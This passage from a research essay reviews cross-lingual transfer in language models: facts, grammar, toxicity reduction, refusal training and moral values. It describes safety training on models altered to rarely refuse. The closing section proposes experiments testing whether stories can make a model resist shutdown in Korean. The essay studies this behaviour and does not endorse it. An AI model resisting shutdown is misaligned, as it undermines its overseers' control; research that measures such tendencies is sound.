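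With only the sentences containing both subject and answer removed, the model still answered correctly in Persian on 30.1 per cent of the facts it got wrong in English, so it was probably learning some of them from the Persian text. Oji and colleagues suspect that it combined information from several sentences. For example, the filter would keep "He died in Princeton" in an article about Einstein because the sentence doesn't name him.

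The transfer rate in the strict condition rose from 39.9 to 49.9 per cent when the wrong answers were drawn at random from the same category. On an easier test, correct answers that come from clues can therefore look like transferred knowledge.

#### Well-known and little-known subjects

The more often the English text named a subject, the more often facts about it carried over. In the strict condition, the transfer rate for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions was close to that of the original English model. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it was between 46 and 51 per cent. For subjects with more than a million mentions, it was 51 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the model trained on the complete Persian text.

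Facts about Persian subjects, such as historical figures from Iran, had a transfer rate of 25.0 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for other facts. But the model got just 21.1 per cent of the facts about Persian subjects right in English, about what guessing would achieve. Of those roughly 24 facts, it got about six right in Persian. The low transfer rate therefore mainly shows that the model had little knowledge of these subjects in English to transfer.

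### Why so little carried over

Besides the facts, the strict condition may have removed text that the model needed to match names across languages. If the Persian text never mentions Einstein, the model is never trained on the Persian spelling of his name, which shares no letters with the English one. It then has to match the two from spelling alone. Ordinary Persian articles about relativity would help it make that connection even if they left out where he died. The low transfer rate may therefore combine two failures, one to identify the person and one to retrieve the fact.

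The neutral sentences don't settle this, because they kept the spelling of the name but revealed as little as possible about who the person was. The model did even worse with them in the main test, but slightly better when the researchers phrased the test as questions and answers. When the model can identify a person in Persian, the true transfer rate may lie between the 39.9 per cent measured under the strict condition and the 48.9 per cent measured with the weaker filter, which still let some facts through.

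Lucky guesses also lower the transfer rate. The model got 51.6 per cent of the facts right in English. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know a fact, almost a quarter of those correct answers would be lucky guesses, with no knowledge to transfer.

Shared concepts alone don't guarantee that a fact will carry over. To answer in Persian, the model has to recognise the subject, retrieve the fact and express the answer, and any of these steps can fail. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) provides some evidence that questions Llama 3.1 8B could answer in both English and another language tended to have better-aligned representations than those it could answer only in English. The difference appeared in 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and alignment measure, though only eight of the differences were statistically significant. Two languages can therefore be well aligned on average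 and still poorly aligned for a particular question.

Another possible reason is that a model stores a fact in a form tied to English words. This is a conjecture, but it would fit Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence on simple facts comes mostly from the upper layers.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) compared several methods of making a model's representations of different languages more similar. They improved the transfer of general knowledge between languages, but all of them made answers to culturally specific questions worse. For example, a question about breakfast may have different right answers in Korean and English, and a model that represents the two questions identically has no basis for choosing between them.

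### How much one language helps another

A model can also gain general skill in one language from text in another. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this by asking how much training a model needs to reach a given loss. They trained one model on the target language alone for $D_{\text{mono}}$ tokens (42 billion) and recorded its loss. They trained a second model on equal parts of the target language and a source language, and counted the tokens, $D_{\text{bi}}$, that it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score from source $s$ to target $t$ is

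$$\text{BTS}_{s\to t}=-\frac{D_{\text{bi}}-2D_{\text{mono}}}{D_{\text{mono}}}$$

If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the target language, so the source language has neither helped nor hindered and the score is 0. If it needs 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

The researchers published scores for every pairing of 30 languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, a method that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. English was among the five most helpful source languages for 19 of the 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13.

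Language pairs that shared a family or a script tended to score higher, and script had the larger effect. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. These negative averages mean that adding a second language usually slowed the model's learning of the first, even after allowing for the smaller share of text. Limited capacity is a likely reason. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model serving four times as many languages equally well needs 1.4 times as many parameters, but 32 per cent less text in each language. The reduction in text is evidence that languages help one another when the model has enough capacity.

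They interpret the effect of script as evidence that shared word fragments are a main route for transfer. This seems at odds with the Fake-English experiments, in which removing every shared character hardly affected accuracy. But those experiments tested models on how sentences relate, while the transfer score measures how well a model predicts the next token, where a familiar name or loanword helps directly. Languages with the same script are also often related in other ways.

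Transfer in one direction is also a poor predictor of transfer in the other. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11, although related languages with the same script, such as French and Spanish, helped each other about equally. The effect of Korean text on English answers may therefore differ in size from the effect of English text on Korean answers.

### Learning English second

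In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) examined grammar and the effects of learning one language before another. They trained small GPT-2 models, each on one of 15 first languages, and introduced English at the start or after a quarter, half or three-quarters of the training. From then on, the models trained on both languages. The researchers filtered out sentences that mixed languages, including about 48 million in Indonesian.

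They tested the models on 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and compared each bilingual model with a model trained only on English. Positive transfer is the share of pairs that only the bilingual model got right, and negative transfer is the share that only the English model got right. Counting them separately matters because equal gains and losses would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

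First languages that differed more from English in syntax did more harm, and the pattern became clearer the later English was introduced. When English was present from the start of training, the correlation between syntactic distance and negative transfer had a magnitude of 0.37 and was not statistically significant. The magnitude rose to 0.74 when English was introduced three-quarters of the way through.

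The total amount of negative transfer is harder to interpret. A model that began English training late had much less English data than the English-only model, so it would have made more mistakes whatever its first language. But this can't explain the differences between first languages, because all 15 models in each group began English training at the same point.

In further tests, the researchers put a translation of the grammatical sentence into the model's first language before each English pair. This helped models whose first language was German, French or Spanish and misled those that had started with Japanese, Korean or Thai, and both effects grew through the later layers. The effects were smaller in models trained on the same amounts of text with the two languages mixed from the start than in models that learned one language after the other.

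Translations helped the models, but a first-language sentence with the same grammatical construction and different words helped little more than an unrelated sentence. It should have helped more if the models had represented the construction independently of its words. The models seem to have needed the matching words, which may have given away the answer because the translation always matched the correct sentence. This counts against abstract grammar in these small models, but in larger models Boguraev and colleagues found a direction for number that still worked after they replaced the verbs.

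Issam and colleagues also rewrote seven of the languages in Latin letters and trained new models on them. Translations then helped more with the English sentences, but the change in harm was not statistically significant. Since only the script had changed, this is better evidence that script itself matters than a comparison of different languages.

### Less toxic in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an early result on model behavior in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Their 24,576 pairs were all in English, and each contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. They then had the models continue each prompt 25 times, using prompts in 17 languages, and recorded how often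 at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

To save computation, the researchers trained less than 2 per cent of the parameters in the larger models, but every parameter in the two smallest. The larger models' smaller improvement therefore doesn't show that size hinders transfer.

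Researchers used English text to find 36 neurons in mGPT that promoted toxic words. Some of these neurons promoted words on the same subject, such as sex or corruption, in several languages. Reducing the activity of all 36 lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The English training had also reduced the neurons' activity in every language, which explains how it could affect languages it never included.

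Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose representations were better aligned with English. Li and colleagues measured alignment for each language by how often the model's representation of a toxic prompt was closest to that of its English translation. Across languages, this rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian and other languages close to English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. However, those four also had the least training text, so the correlation doesn't show that alignment caused the larger reductions.

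The result also doesn't require much abstraction. A model could become less toxic in Korean by avoiding the Korean equivalents of English insults, and alignment between translations would be enough to explain that. A harder test would be whether it also avoids threats and contempt expressed in polite language.

### Refusals in 12 languages

Refusing a harmful request depends on what the user is asking for, so avoiding offensive words is not enough. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to rarely refuse. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version to refuse in one language at a time and tested it in 12 European languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still received a harmful answer in four of those languages.

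| Training language | English | French | Polish | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 49.7% | 79.0% | 53.9% |
| English | 0.9% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 19.6% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 12.3% | 33.0% | 8.1% |

Training in English reduced harmful answers in Latvian slightly more than training in Latvian did, but after training in Latvian, more than a third of the English requests still got harmful answers. As with the ATLAS scores, transfer in one direction poorly predicted transfer in the other.

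Some of this success may come from the model answering in a different language. After English-only training, the 8-billion-parameter model answered in the language of the question far less often, with a drop of nearly 40 per cent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A model that refuses a Slovenian request in English has understood the request, but it hasn't transferred the refusal to its writing in Slovenian.

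The 70-billion-parameter model nearly always answered in the language of the question, so it provides a cleaner test. English-only training reduced its average rate of harmful answers from 67.9 to 5.1 per cent, but the rate in Slovenian was still 19.8 per cent. Training on all 12 languages, with 12 times as many examples, lowered the average to 0.5 per cent. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough to make a model safe in other languages. That is a sensible standard for safety, but most of the effect did carry over, which matters more for the question of influence.

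These models had learned to refuse before other developers altered them. The new training may therefore have restored a behavior that already worked in several languages, which could be easier than teaching a new one.

The gaps also vary by model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after safety training in widely used languages alone, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers 1.2 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 5.9 per cent on the same multilingual test. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) links such gaps to a weak connection between requests in low-resource languages and the model's representation of harm in English, though its evidence is correlational. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that alignment doesn't straightforwardly predict whether refusal transfers, so the correlation for toxicity may not apply to other behaviour.

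### Compassion, personality and moral judgement

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested whether later English training would erode a value a model already had. The researchers took a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained on texts about compassion for animals, then trained one copy on general helpfulness and another on programming, both in English. On questions about the treatment of animals, the programming copy scored 32 points higher than the helpfulness copy in English and 26 points higher in other languages.

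English data therefore changed how the model expressed a value in other languages nearly as much as it did in English. The experiment doesn't show that the compassion texts themselves worked across languages, since it didn't include a model trained without them.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that the model encodes compassion more deeply than general moral reasoning, because the two copies differed in moral reasoning when tested in English but not in a combined test in English, Malay and Hindi. I doubt this contrast is reliable. They report that the programming copy was 25.5 points ahead in English, 0.8 behind in Malay and 5.3 behind in Hindi. With equal numbers of questions in each language, it should have been about 6 points ahead overall, but it was 1 point behind. The English gap must have been much smaller in the combined test. The programming copy also answered Hindi questions in Hindi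 more often, 60 per cent of the time compared with 23 per cent for the helpfulness copy.

Personality can also carry over. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged the effects of training on English dialogue into Korean and Chinese models, and their personalities shifted in the intended direction. Transfer can start from other languages too. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), researchers built vectors from Chinese data and added them to a model's activity, which also shifted the values the model expressed in five other languages.

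Moral reasoning seems to transfer better between similar languages than between similar cultures. *MET* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in each of six languages. Training in either Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb last, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Korean and Chinese cultures share a Confucian background, but training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. If the model had mainly learned moral ideas, one might expect more transfer between Korean and Chinese than between Korean and Hindi, but these differences are small.

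### Do dispositions cross more easily than facts?

The results for toxicity and refusal look much stronger than those for facts. Dispositions might transfer between languages more easily for two reasons, which are plausible but conjectural. First, thousands of examples all push the model towards the same behaviour, so whatever their gradients have in common adds up, whereas a fact concerns one name and one answer, and its gradient may have little in common with those of other facts. Second, training can reduce toxicity by lowering the activity of neurons the model already uses in many languages, while a fact needs a particular connection between a subject and an answer.

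The experiments don't fairly compare how facts and conduct transfer between languages. The model in the Persian study was smaller than any of the models trained to be less toxic or to refuse, and the researchers had removed every Persian mention of the subjects. The conduct experiments didn't remove anything comparable from the other languages. The tests also differ, because many replies count as a refusal, but only one of five candidates is the right place of death.

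A fairer experiment would use English to teach one model facts about invented people and an invented habit, such as declining to discuss a harmless topic, with the same number of examples for each. The researchers would then test both in Persian. They would also need to introduce each invented person in Persian, without stating the fact, so that the model could recognise the name.

Even if dispositions crossed between languages more easily, that would not explain how a story could influence the Korean shutdown reply. Li and colleagues and Krasnodębska and colleagues trained models on direct examples of the desired behaviour, whereas a novel about a ship's computer that wants to stay with its crew contains no AI assistant refusing a user's request. To test whether themes cross between languages, researchers would have to train one model on English stories in which the lighthouse keeper begs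 to stay and another on versions in which he accepts the closure, then compare how often each model resists shutdown in Korean.
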